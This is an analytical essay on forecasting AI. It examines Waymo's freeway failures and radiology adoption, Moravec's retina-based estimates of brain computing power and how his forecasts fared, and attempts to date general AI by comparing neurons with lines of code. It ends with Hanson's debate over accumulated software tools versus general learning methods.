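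Construction zones on freeways have caused the most trouble. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, reports 13 incidents in April and May 2026. Waymo told SFist (2026) that its cars pass safely through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, which would make the failure rate about one in 47,000. The failure rate on freeways is probably higher, because the 10,000 seems to cover every kind of road and the 13 incidents were on freeways.

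Some of these failures were perceptual. According to the OECD's *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S* (2026), the cars failed to recognise signs that a ramp was closed. In other cases the software made an error of judgement by giving priority to avoiding a different hazard. In November a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. It probably detected the police cars but failed to interpret what the officers were doing.

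Regulation has mostly followed these failures. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, after an earlier restriction and a software fix had not solved the problem. The state had approved a large expansion of the service in August. So regulators have slowed Waymo down, but they don't seem to be holding back cars that are otherwise ready for freeways. Medicare's rule on scans, by contrast, applies however accurate the software is.

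On ordinary streets, cost now seems to be the main limit on self-driving cars. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo and some smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion between July and September 2026, on revenue of $372 million. In California, Waymo's cars had no passenger for 47.9% of the miles they drove in that period. Waymo still reportedly plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). It would be unlikely to buy that many if it thought the cars could not see well enough to drive in cities.

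### Whether evolved perception was the obstacle

Most radiologists and drivers still have their jobs, as the argument that vision is hard to automate because it evolved so long ago would predict. But machines have completely replaced the driver on half a million trips a week, while a physician still signs off on nearly every American scan. The argument implies that radiologists should be easier to replace than drivers, because they look at still images and have time to think. A driver has to track moving things and react at once, as animals have done for hundreds of millions of years.

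The difference has more to do with how the two jobs are organised. Waymo can get a permit, accept responsibility for its own cars and sell a complete trip. The maker of a model that finds rib fractures can sell only one small part of a radiologist's work, and the hospital still needs a physician for the rest and for the insurance.

Weak perception probably accounts for most of the first decade of delay in driving, and it still limits which scans a model can read and which roads a car can use. In radiology, though, better perception would not be enough to remove the physician while the payment and insurance rules remain in place. The argument from evolved skills is right that machines must match people at seeing before they can take over work that depends on it, but replacing workers can then take years longer for reasons unrelated to evolution. The number of people still employed in a job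 is therefore a poor measure of how hard its perceptual skills were to reproduce.

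## Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec's forecasts of human-level machines use the argument from size and do not depend on the age of human skills. He based the best known of them on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He took a part of the brain whose work a computer program could already do, found how much computing the program needed, and scaled up to the whole brain. The retina suited this method because neuroscientists understood it unusually well, and because Moravec had spent years writing robot vision programs that did similar work.

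### The calculation

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows.

1. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain. Each one reports whether there is an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image.
2. The retina processes about ten images a second, so it makes ten million of these detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one detection.
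4. Matching the retina therefore takes 10<sup>7</sup> × 100 = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions a second.
5. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10<sup>5</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>14</sup>, or 100 trillion, instructions a second.

This comes to 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, assuming the brain has 100 billion neurons, the usual figure at the time. Moravec thought this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He was estimating the computing power needed for efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons, without copying the individual cells.

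The last step assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina. Moravec admits in *Ripples and Puddles* that most of the brain is still mysterious, but he thinks its neurons do about as much computing as those in the visual system.

Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running about 3 trillion instructions a second, or a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. If so, Kasparov's close match with Deep Blue in 1997 supported the estimate.

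This check is weak, because nobody had measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply to chess. If the estimate for the brain had been 10<sup>15</sup>, the fraction would have been one three-hundredth, which sounds just as plausible. The result also depends on the chess program. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament against strong human players while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. The same check using that program would have given an estimate of the brain's power ten thousand times lower.

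### How the multiplier changes the answer

Moravec revised his estimate twice, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In the early 1970s he counted switching events in the brain and got about 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second. In the mid-1980s, for *Mind Children*, he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10<sup>13</sup>. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10<sup>14</sup>.

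For the switching count in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) assumed that the brain had 40 billion neurons and that each could switch between firing and not firing a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits a second. By the same measure, the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, produced at most 8.5 million bits a second while carrying out about a million instructions. The brain was therefore equivalent to nearly five million PDP-10s. Moravec called this "about a million", which together would carry out 10<sup>12</sup> instructions a second.

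The second estimate doesn't follow from the number of neurons. Moravec counted about 100 million neurons in the retina, so a brain with 86 billion has 860 times as many. Multiplying by 860 gives 8.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> instructions a second, but he needed a multiplier of 10,000 to get 10<sup>13</sup>.

One way to get a ratio of about 10,000 is to leave out the retina's 100 million or so light-sensitive cells and count only the 10 million or so that process their signals, which gives 8,600. But Moravec may instead have chosen 10,000 as a compromise between the ratios of neurons (about 1,000) and volumes (about 100,000). In his report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Carlsmith quotes a passage from *Mind Children* that says the retina's neurons are "smaller and more tightly packed than average". That would be a reason to go above the ratio of neurons, so the compromise seems more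 likely. Moravec's 2004 account probably simplified what he had done.

The ratio of volumes is uncertain too. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A retina of exactly that size would have a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, and a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres would be 30,000 times as large. Carlsmith cites another estimate of 0.4 cubic centimetres for the retina, which makes the brain only 3,750 times as large. He also considers scaling by synapses, which gives the highest estimates.

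| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | Instructions a second |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 860 | 8.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Volume, with the larger retina | 3,750 | 3.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Neurons, without light-sensitive cells | 8,600 | 8.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Volume, with Moravec's multiplier | 100,000 | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1 million | 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> |

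The highest answer is more than a thousand times the lowest. This gap has a limited effect on a forecast because computing gets cheaper so quickly. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, estimated that the price of computing was falling tenfold about every four years. At that rate, a thousandfold error moves the date by only about 12 years.

### The forecasts and what happened

Moravec turned each estimate into a date by extending the trend in the price of computing. In the 1978 essay, for example, he noted that a million dollars would buy a thousand small computers, each slightly less powerful than a PDP-10. He expected the price of computing to fall by a factor of 100 over the next five years and by another factor of 10 over the following five. A million dollars would then buy the equivalent of a million such computers, enough to match a human brain.

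| Forecast made | Operations a second | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10<sup>12</sup> | Within about ten years, in a project on the scale of Apollo | Nobody funded the project |
| 1978 | 10<sup>12</sup> | Within ten years, for a million dollars | Wrong by at least a decade |
| Late 1970s | 10<sup>12</sup> | A supercomputer within about 20 years | Right |
| 1988 | 10<sup>13</sup> | A $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 | Right |
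| 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> | A $1,000 computer in the 2020s | About right |
| 2009 | 10<sup>14</sup> | Another 20 or 30 years | Too late |

The 1978 forecast was wrong because computing did not get cheaper as fast as Moravec expected. In 1998 a machine that could do a few trillion instructions a second still cost tens of millions of dollars. The 1988 forecast was somewhat cautious, since the $10,000 V100 could do about ten times as many operations a second as it required by 2020.

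Testing the 1998 forecast requires a conversion, because Moravec counted instructions and chip makers now quote FLOP/s. Grace used a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to data on real computers:

millions of FLOP/s = 2.3 × (millions of instructions a second)<sup>0.89</sup>

The formula converts Moravec's 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second to about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s. Because the formula is approximate, a range of 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s is a safer target.

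In January 2025 Nvidia began selling the RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, at a list price of $1,999. Nvidia rates it at about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. American consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so the card cost about $1,000 in 1997 dollars. The $999 RTX 5080 is rated at 5.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, which is above the lower target even without adjusting for inflation. Buyers also need a computer to put the card in, and many paid more than the list price. Even so, the forecast was impressive for one made 27 years earlier.

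It was also better than his later one. Grace quotes Moravec saying in 2009 that home computers had reached 10,000 million instructions a second and would need another 20 or 30 years to close the gap. He seems to have been looking at ordinary processors, although graphics chips were already much faster.

By Moravec's measures, a gaming card, the RTX 5090, now matches the brain in arithmetic but has only about a three-thousandth of its memory. In the 1998 paper, Moravec estimated the brain's memory at one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes. Hard disks could hold 100 terabytes but would take many hours to read through it, whereas Moravec thought a computer that works at human speed should be able to run through its memory in about a second.

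### Whether the retina represents the brain

The retina is an unusual part of the brain. Carlsmith notes that it changes less with experience than other parts and is specialised for one set of tasks. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020), Baccus, a Stanford neurobiologist, says that neurons in the cortex have more connections, with up to tens of thousands of inputs each. Signals in the retina also travel mostly in one direction, while regions of the cortex constantly send signals back to one another. Baccus thought this feedback might make the exact timing of spikes more important, but that scaling up from the retina by volume might still work.

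Other experts are more favourable to Moravec. The Caltech biologist Markus Meister sees nothing especially simple about the retina, which probably has about a hundred types of cell. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), he was sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to get an upper limit on the brain's computing power. He pointed out that neurons are noisy, so the brain uses huge numbers of them to represent a single quantity, which a computer doesn't need to do. Moravec argued that vision matters so much to survival that evolution may have made the retina do more computing for its size than average brain tissue. In that case, his method would overestimate the brain's computing power.

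A bigger problem is that the figure for the retina itself may be too low, because neuroscientists have found that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement. For example, it anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to changes in light, and suppresses vision while the eyes jump from one point to another.

Baccus and his colleagues built a neural network that predicts when the retina's output cells will fire. Predicting one cell's output for one second takes about 20 billion FLOP. About 95% of this computation is in the network's first layer, which many cells can share, so predicting 2,500 cells takes only 22.4 billion FLOP, or about 9 million per cell. For a million cells, the total would be about 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Multiplying by his factor of 100,000 would then give an estimate of 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain.

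But predicting when each cell fires is harder than finding the edges and movements that the cells signal. Carlsmith compares Baccus's retina model with a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, which needs about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s to process ten pictures a second. Those pictures have about 50,000 points each. With a million points, as in Moravec's calculation, the network would need about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s. This is 200 times Moravec's figure but a fiftieth of the figure from Baccus's model, and it includes the computation for recognising the object as well as finding its edges. Moravec's figure is therefore probably too low, but by much less than a factor of ten thousand.

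### How much one neuron computes

Some researchers think Moravec was wrong to treat neurons as simple. The AI researcher Tim Dettmers argued in a 2015 blog post that a single neuron resembles an entire convolutional network. His main evidence was the dendritic spike, an electrical pulse that starts in one branch of a neuron's dendrites and amplifies the signals in neighbouring branches. These spikes let each branch do some processing before the signal reaches the cell body. Dettmers concluded that earlier estimates of the brain's computing power were much too low, and that machine intelligence was unlikely to rapidly surpass human intelligence this century.

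Beniaguev and colleagues later trained neural networks to reproduce the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. Carlsmith estimates that their approach takes about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s per neuron, compared with Moravec's 1,000 instructions per second. For 86 billion neurons, the total is nearly 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, about ten million times Moravec's estimate. If the price of computing kept falling tenfold every four years, the higher estimate would delay his forecast by 28 years, to the 2050s.

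Some experts who accept that dendrites do their own processing don't think modeling it takes much computation. Meister said that two simple model neurons, one for the cell body and one for the far end of the dendrites, can capture a cortical neuron fairly well, which roughly doubles the computation. In his conversation with Open Philanthropy, Baccus described a similar view in which each neuron is a small two-layer network, and recalled an estimate of about five dendritic units per cell.

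The estimates differ so much partly because reproducing everything a component does can take far more computation than doing its useful work. Carlsmith illustrates this with the V100, a chip with about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that it does 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. It does about 10<sup>14</sup>, so this method overestimates its power by a factor of 200,000. Nobody knows whether the estimate based on detailed neuron models is wrong by a similar factor.

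Image recognition gives another reason to doubt that each neuron does 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s of useful work. ResNet-152 needs about 10<sup>10</sup> operations to label one photograph, and networks of its kind beat the more practised person on ImageNet in 2015. Moravec puts the number of neurons in the visual cortex at ten billion, so if each did that much useful work in a second, people should be far better at recognising objects than they are. Labelling photographs is only a small part of seeing, but it is hard to believe that the rest accounts for a ten-billion-fold difference. Dettmers and Beniaguev are probably right that neurons are complicated, but this doesn't show that a machine needs the same complexity to do a person's work.

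### Whether progress follows computing power

Even a correct estimate of the brain's computing power would give only the date when hardware will be sufficient. John McCarthy made this objection in May 1976 in his reply to Moravec (1976), *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He wrote that, with the ideas then current, even computers a billion times as powerful might not reach human-level intelligence. He still thought that existing computers might be enough with the right programs.

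McCarthy proposed that Moravec test whether computers lacked only speed by letting one process a picture overnight and showing the result. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 would take 160,000 seconds to process one picture as thoroughly as a person does, and a newer model would take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours.

Moravec reports in the 1978 version of his essay that he often had to process tens of pictures before he could tell whether a change to his program had helped. At nine hours a picture, 30 pictures would take 11 days, so a researcher could try only about 30 changes a year. Slow computers therefore also slow the search for the right program.

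Moravec's 1998 paper generalised this to claim that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster computers, which he used to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. Computers as a whole became a hundred thousand times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second. According to Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, this was because researchers moved from $10 million machines in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Once their computers began to improve after 1990, programs could soon read text and recognise speech, and robots drove long distances.

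Computing power and AI ability both rose during the 1990s, which is weak evidence that one caused the other, since many other things improved too. Chess is better evidence because companies lent chess programmers their largest machines for publicity. Chess programs therefore avoided the 30-year stall and improved steadily from beginner level in 1956 to world champion in 1997. But chess was easier to program than most tasks, because its rules are exact and every game has a clear result.

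Events since 1998 have mostly supported Moravec. Deep learning, for example, worked well only once researchers had graphics chips. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) describes spending months at Oxford designing specialised vision systems, which a simpler system trained with far more computation beat in early 2021. He now regards Moravec's claim as one of the most consequential in the field.

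But AI did not arrive as soon as the hardware did. Moravec chose $1,000 as the price at which human-like machines would make economic sense. Grace objected that this was much too low, because a computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker paid $50 an hour is worth about $1 million. She calculated from Moravec's estimate that hardware equivalent to a brain cost about $3 an hour in 2015 and had been cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker since about 2009. If hardware had been the only obstacle, machines should have started replacing well-paid professionals then. They didn't, so either Moravec's estimate was too low or the software took at least another decade.

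The roundworm *C. elegans*, which nobody had simulated faithfully by 2020, also shows that computing power is not enough. At 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, its 302 neurons are equivalent to about 300,000 instructions per second, which a computer could do in the 1960s. Moravec meant his conversion for groups of about a thousand neurons, so it may not apply to so small an animal, but modern computers would be fast enough even if the estimate were far too low. Researchers had not simulated the worm faithfully because they did not know enough about how its neurons work.

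Moravec foresaw how developers would get around this lack of knowledge. He expected most of a robot's program to be learned from examples. Large computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robot's own, would do the training, and the manufacturer would copy the result into every machine. Developers now train their models in much the same way, although the most capable ones also need data-centre computers to run. No $1,000 computer can yet do most of a person's work, even though the computing power he thought it would need can now be bought.

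Moravec's earliest estimate for vision was close to the computing speed later used to train AlexNet. In his 1978 essay, he calculated that a PDP-10 was 1.6 million times too slow to match human sight. AlexNet's developers trained it in 2012 on two gaming cards that cost about $500 each. Together, the cards could do about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s, roughly three million times the speed of a PDP-10. Some of this agreement must be luck, since training took several days and AlexNet could only label photographs. McCarthy was also partly right, because the cards would have been little use without the right learning method and labelled pictures.

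## Neurons against lines of code

Moravec compared the brain with computer hardware, but a forecaster can also compare it with software, by assuming that a program able to do what the brain does will need about as many parts as the brain. The 2001 post to the SL4 mailing list comes closest to a published forecast of this kind. Nobody seems to have published the simplest version, which matches one line of code to one neuron, so the calculation below is a reconstruction. It uses the neuron count, the size of a very large program, and the rate at which such programs grow.

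### How large programs are

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most servers and every Android phone. Its source code is public, so anyone can count the lines. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the blogger sk ran four counting tools on the version of 30 June 2026 and got totals between 40.4 and 43.2 million lines. The lowest total is about two million too low because the tool didn't recognise one type of source file. The highest includes every line of every file. About 32.4 million lines contain code, and most of the rest are comments or blank.

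Google keeps most of its software in one shared repository, which is far larger than Linux. According to *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*, it held about two billion lines in January 2015, and Google's developers changed about 15 million lines a week in 2014. In 2024, Google engineers Nikolov and Taneja described it only as "billions of lines of code" (*Accelerating code migrations with AI*).

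### How fast programs grow

Estimates of the time code takes to double differ by a factor of eleven.

| What grew | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All open-source code, in a 2008 study | 14 months |
| Linux, 1991 to 2015 | 2.2 years |
| Typical growing project | 3.5 years |
| Linux, 2015 to early 2025 | Just under 10 years |
| Linux, early 2025 to June 2026 | 13 years |

*FLOSS doubles every 14 months!* (Wheeler, 2009) reports the fastest rate, which comes from a study of more than 5,000 projects. That rate is for the total amount of open-source code, which grows whenever someone starts a new project, so it doesn't measure how fast a single program grows.

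The 3.5-year doubling time is more relevant. *The Long-Term Growth Rate of Evolving Software* (Hatton, Spinellis and van Genuchten, 2016) analysed 404 million lines of code and found that the median project grew by 21% a year. The middle half of projects grew by between 8% and 47% a year, which corresponds to doubling times from nine years to less than two. It excluded projects whose histories didn't look like continuous development, so its estimate describes software that people keep adding to.

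The Linux kernel's growth has slowed. The Linux Foundation's *Anniversary of First Linux Kernel Release* gives 10,239 lines for the first version and more than 19 million for July 2015, or nearly 11 doublings in 24 years. Leemhuis reports in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* that the next doubling, from 20 to 40 million, took almost a decade. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025) puts the version that passed the mark at 40,063,856 lines. The kernel has grown by 7.8% in the about 17 months since then.

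Linux has stopped growing exponentially. It gained about 2.1 million lines a year between 2015 and 2025 and has gained about 2.2 million a year since. When a program grows by the same number of lines every year, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

### The calculation

If a program keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time it takes to reach the size of the brain is

years = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(parts in the brain / lines in the program).

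For example, the brain's 86 billion neurons are about 1,990 times the 43.2 million lines in Linux. It would take about 11 doublings for Linux to match the neuron count (2^11 = 2,048). If each doubling took ten years, that would be 110 years, or until about 2136.

The table repeats the calculation with other figures: the kernel's total for June 2026, Google's total for January 2015, 16 billion neurons for the cortex and 100 trillion synapses.

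| Program | Compared with | Doublings | Years at 3.5 per doubling | Years at 10 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's code | Neurons in the cortex | 3.0 | 11 | 30 |
| Google's code | All neurons | 5.4 | 19 | 54 |
| Linux | Neurons in the cortex | 8.5 | 30 | 85 |
| Linux | All neurons | 11.0 | 38 | 110 |
| Google's code | Synapses | 15.6 | 55 | 156 |
| Linux | Synapses | 21.1 | 74 | 211 |

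A doubling time of 3.5 years, in the first row, implies that general AI arrived in the middle of 2025, while one of ten years, in the last row, implies that it will arrive in the 2230s.

Even this range depends on exponential growth. If Linux keeps growing by 2.2 million lines a year, it will reach 86 billion lines in about 39,000 years. Google would have needed about 110 years to write that many if all 15 million lines that changed each week in 2014 had been new.

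### Why the units set the date

The table quietly assumes that one line of code does the work of one neuron, or of one synapse. Without that assumption, the formula needs another term, *k*, for the number of lines that do the work of one neuron:

years = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(*k* × neurons / lines).

Nobody knows what *k* is, or whether any single number would be right. Suppose two forecasters both use Linux, 86 billion neurons and a doubling time of ten years. One assumes a line of code can do the work of a thousand neurons and predicts general AI in ten years, while the other assumes a line does the work of two neurons and predicts it in a hundred. They agree on every measured quantity, so their forecasts differ only because of *k*. The ratio in the SL4 post, a fifth of an instruction per neuron, would take 23 years off the answer, even without the code reuse the post allows for.

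Measurement errors affect the date much less than the choice of what to count. Among the nine brains whose neurons researchers have counted by dissolving the tissue, the highest count is about one and a half times the lowest, a difference of only six years if code doubles every ten years. Leaving out the comments and blank lines in Linux adds four years. By contrast, counting synapses instead of neurons adds 102 years, and using Google's code instead of Linux removes 55. The growth rate also has a large effect, but it too depends mostly on whether the code counted is one kernel, a typical project or all the open-source code in the world.

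A forecaster could count system calls, the requests that other programs can make to an operating system's kernel, instead of lines of code. Israeli and Feitelson point out in *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution* that system calls can also be used to measure an operating system's growth. Using them would give yet another date, and there would be no more reason to believe it than the others.

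It is also unclear why a longer program should be more intelligent. The roundworm *C. elegans* can find food, and the first version of Linux could not, although it had 34 times as many lines as the worm has neurons. More than half of the kernel's code consists of drivers, which let it work with particular hardware. The driver for AMD's graphics chips alone has about 6.35 million lines, many of them machine-generated lists of hardware settings. When Linux gains another two million lines, it is usually because manufacturers have released more devices.

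Military aircraft provide a longer test. Hatton and colleagues cite NASA figures of 1,000 lines of software for the F-4 in 1960 and 5.7 million for the F-35. That is over 12 doublings, more than Linux needs to match the neuron count. The F-35's software does far more than the F-4's, but few people would call it a step towards general AI.

The past growth of code may also be a poor guide to its future growth. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generated 25% of the company's new code in October 2024 and 75% by 2026. If Google's programmers still write as many lines as before, the company now produces about three times as much new code as in 2024. Better AI would then be making programs longer, which is the reverse of the cause and effect that the forecast assumes.

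### Hanson's argument from accumulated tools

The economist Robin Hanson's argument from software is better because it doesn't require converting neurons into lines of code. It goes roughly as follows.

1. The brain contains many different modules, and a single task may use many of them.
2. Evolution found this design through an enormous search.
3. Complex systems usually improve through many small changes, and seldom through a few big ones.
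4. Software has improved in this way for decades.
5. Therefore general AI will probably come from the gradual accumulation of many software tools.

Hanson presented much of this case in an interview with Open Philanthropy, which published its notes as *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016). They discussed whether a single AI could improve so fast that it overtook everyone else within weeks. People who think it could often believe that the brain relies on a small number of algorithms, so a few more advances as important as deep learning might be enough. Hanson thinks the brain has too many different parts for that.

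The number of parts in a system affects how much improving one part can help. Suppose a task depends on two modules that each work 60% of the time. The system succeeds 36% of the time, and perfecting one module raises this to 60%. If the task instead depends on 100 modules that each work 99% of the time, the system succeeds about 37% of the time, but perfecting one module raises this by less than half a percentage point. If the brain is like the second system, no single insight can improve AI much.

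Hanson also drew on his nine years as an AI researcher. Tomasik quotes him as saying that in that time he never saw the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference, and that getting many details right mattered far more. Hanson compared intelligence with the world economy, where a new idea may transform one industry without helping the others much. For example, Google's software advances gave it a large lead in its own industry but were small compared with the whole economy.

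This is a good argument against a sudden jump, but it doesn't show that general AI is far away. A thousand small improvements could take ten years or three hundred, depending on how many remain and how many people are working on them. To get a date, Hanson would need an estimate of how much of the work is already done, and the argument doesn't include one.

### The "AI as Software" project

Open Philanthropy gave Hanson $264,525 over three years to work out in detail what would follow if his view were right. The grant didn't require him to show that this future was the likely one. His proposal, included in George Mason University's *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, assumes that AI reaches human level mainly through "the continued accumulation of software tools and packages". It also assumes that the costs and value of this software follow the patterns of existing software, and that no single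 organisation dominates.

He planned to spend the first year collecting models of software costs and programmer productivity, the second using those models to describe AI close to human level, and the third turning the results into talks and publications. Open Philanthropy said it didn't necessarily think this was the most likely way for AI to develop, but expected the analysis to be useful.

When Hanson announced the grant in *AI As Software Grant*, he challenged critics who expect the software able to do nearly all jobs to differ from the software of the last seventy years. He asked them to say how it will differ, in terms that software engineers or economists would recognise. This was a fair request, because "AI is different" is a weak argument unless someone says what the difference is and why it should speed things up.

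### Code in brains and code in computers

Hanson explained the second premise more fully in the essay *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, which treats both brains and programs as code. He argues that a brain represents "an enormous investment into a search for useful code", while programmers started from almost nothing a few decades ago.

The search also worked under different constraints. A programmer can write a new function in a blank file because memory is cheap. Evolution never separated software from hardware, so it couldn't add code to a brain without adding tissue, which takes up space and uses energy. It could make room only by deleting something old or finding a more compact way to do the same work. Hanson thinks ages of such pressure made brain code tightly integrated and highly abstract, while programmers produce code that is easy to divide into parts but poorly organised. This would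 explain why human-written software "rots", or becomes harder to change as people adapt it, until someone has to rewrite it.

This account is speculative, but if it is right, it is another reason not to compare neurons with lines of code. Hanson points out that a more abstract system needs less code to do the same work. Evolution would then have produced a compact design with a great deal of ability. To match it, a human-written program could need many more lines than the brain has parts, or far fewer if programmers found equally good abstractions.

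In the interview Hanson emphasised that the brain has many different modules, but in the essay he says that its parts are so densely connected that they can't easily work alone. Both can be true, but the second point also complicates the comparison with ordinary software. Software tools accumulate most easily when each is useful by itself, as a spell-checker is, and people can't build a densely connected system by collecting separate tools in the same way. So the more densely connected the brain is, the less we should expect general AI to emerge from a growing collection of ordinary programs.

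### A small part may be missing

In March 2016, Hanson discussed whether most of the brain is simple with Rafal Smigrodzki, on a mailing list. Smigrodzki had once spent several years looking for the genes that wire part of the brain. Hanson accepted that some parts might be simple, and that these might even make up much of the brain. But he argued that the other parts, however small, could still be complicated, and that good substitutes for them could take a long time to find.

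A system can have almost all of its parts and still not work, which is a strong point against any forecast based on size. A car without steering, for example, may have 99% of its parts but can't do 99% of a car's work. Progress is also hard to judge from outside, because a system that lacks one essential part may look nearly finished for decades.

Smigrodzki (2016), in *sciam blog article*, agreed that the brain has complicated older parts, but thought that AI developers could ignore most of them. The brainstem, which evolution wired in detail, mostly runs the body. Intelligence depends mainly on the cortex and a few structures connected to it, which he thought run a fairly uniform learning algorithm. He also noted that changing a mouse's genes and observing the result takes six months to two years, while a programmer can change some code and see the first results in five minutes. He therefore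 expected general AI long before anyone could copy a mouse's brain into a computer.

Tomasik's comparison between the brain and Microsoft Office supports Hanson's side, though it uses the number of developers, in the thousands, instead of lines of code. Effort is a better measure of difficulty than length, since a thousand lines can take an afternoon or a year to write. According to one of the tools sk used, rebuilding Linux would take about 595 people 18 years. At the same effort per line, 86 billion lines would take about 29 million person-years, or more than a thousand years for the 25,000 developers Google had in 2015. Programmers certainly couldn't build a brain if they had to write every part of it.

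Tomasik acknowledged the main objection, that a simple algorithm might be able to adjust all the details without human help. He guessed that this would require enormous amounts of computation, as evolution did. In an essay written mostly in 2014, he put the chance of human-level AI within about 300 years at around 75%, assuming no major disasters.

### The reply from general learning

Tomasik recounts that in 1950 Alan Turing proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it, rather than writing an adult mind by hand. Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

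*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* argues that people learn all their important mental algorithms and are born with only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits. The idea goes back to the discovery that the cortex has a fairly uniform structure. It also fits the fact that blind people can use their visual cortex to process sound.

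Hanson could accept that an adult's brain contains a huge amount of learned detail. The dispute is about whether programmers must write that detail into a machine or a general method can learn it from data. If programmers must write it, progress will depend on their numbers and will probably be slow. With a general learning method, progress will depend much more on data and computing power, which can grow far faster than the number of programmers.

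According to Open Philanthropy's notes, its staff thought that a few insights might let an AI learn quickly how to improve in many areas. The finished system might be very complicated, but a small set of learning algorithms would have produced that complexity. Hanson could then be right that intelligence has many parts, but people would not have to build them one at a time.

Learning does not fully explain the brain. Tomasik notes that the brain also has specialised structures, such as the amygdala for processing fear and the basal ganglia for learning from rewards. Even if one algorithm explains how the cortex sorts its inputs, other parts may work differently. He adds that a person who learns mathematics depends on what earlier generations discovered by trial and error, so human ability also draws on a great deal of accumulated culture. But a machine that learns from text gets much of that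 culture from the text, which supports the general-learning view more than Hanson's.

### How one model came to do many tasks

Atari video games provided an early test. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had debated Hanson on this subject for years, cited a DeepMind program that learned dozens of games from screen images. DeepMind didn't write a separate player for each game or consult experts on each one. Yudkowsky considered this the kind of architectural advance that Hanson had doubted.

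Tomasik was less impressed, because few people had tried hard to write good players for most of these games. The general program was also worse than people at Ms. Pac-Man, which Microsoft researchers beat in 2017 by concentrating on that game alone. The general program scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge until researchers added a form of curiosity that made it explore. Tomasik saw this as an example of progress through small adjustments. He thought the harder problem was connecting many narrow abilities into one system, and he doubted that scaling up existing learning methods alone would solve it.

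Language models are a much harder case for Hanson. Developers train a network to predict the next piece of text in a collection that covers nearly every subject people write about. To predict a recipe, the network has to learn something about cooking, and to predict a program, something about programming. All of this learning adjusts the same parameters, so developers don't write one module for translation and another for chemistry. They then train the same network further on examples of useful answers and on tasks with checkable results.

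As a result, one model can now do work that would once have required many separate programs. Google's programmers use its general Gemini models to write code, and a Gemini model also had the best score on the BabyVision puzzles in January 2026. If abilities were as fragmented as industries, the best programming tool and the best solver of children's picture puzzles would probably come from unrelated projects. Sharing one learning method across tasks has helped far more than Hanson's experience with architectures suggested.

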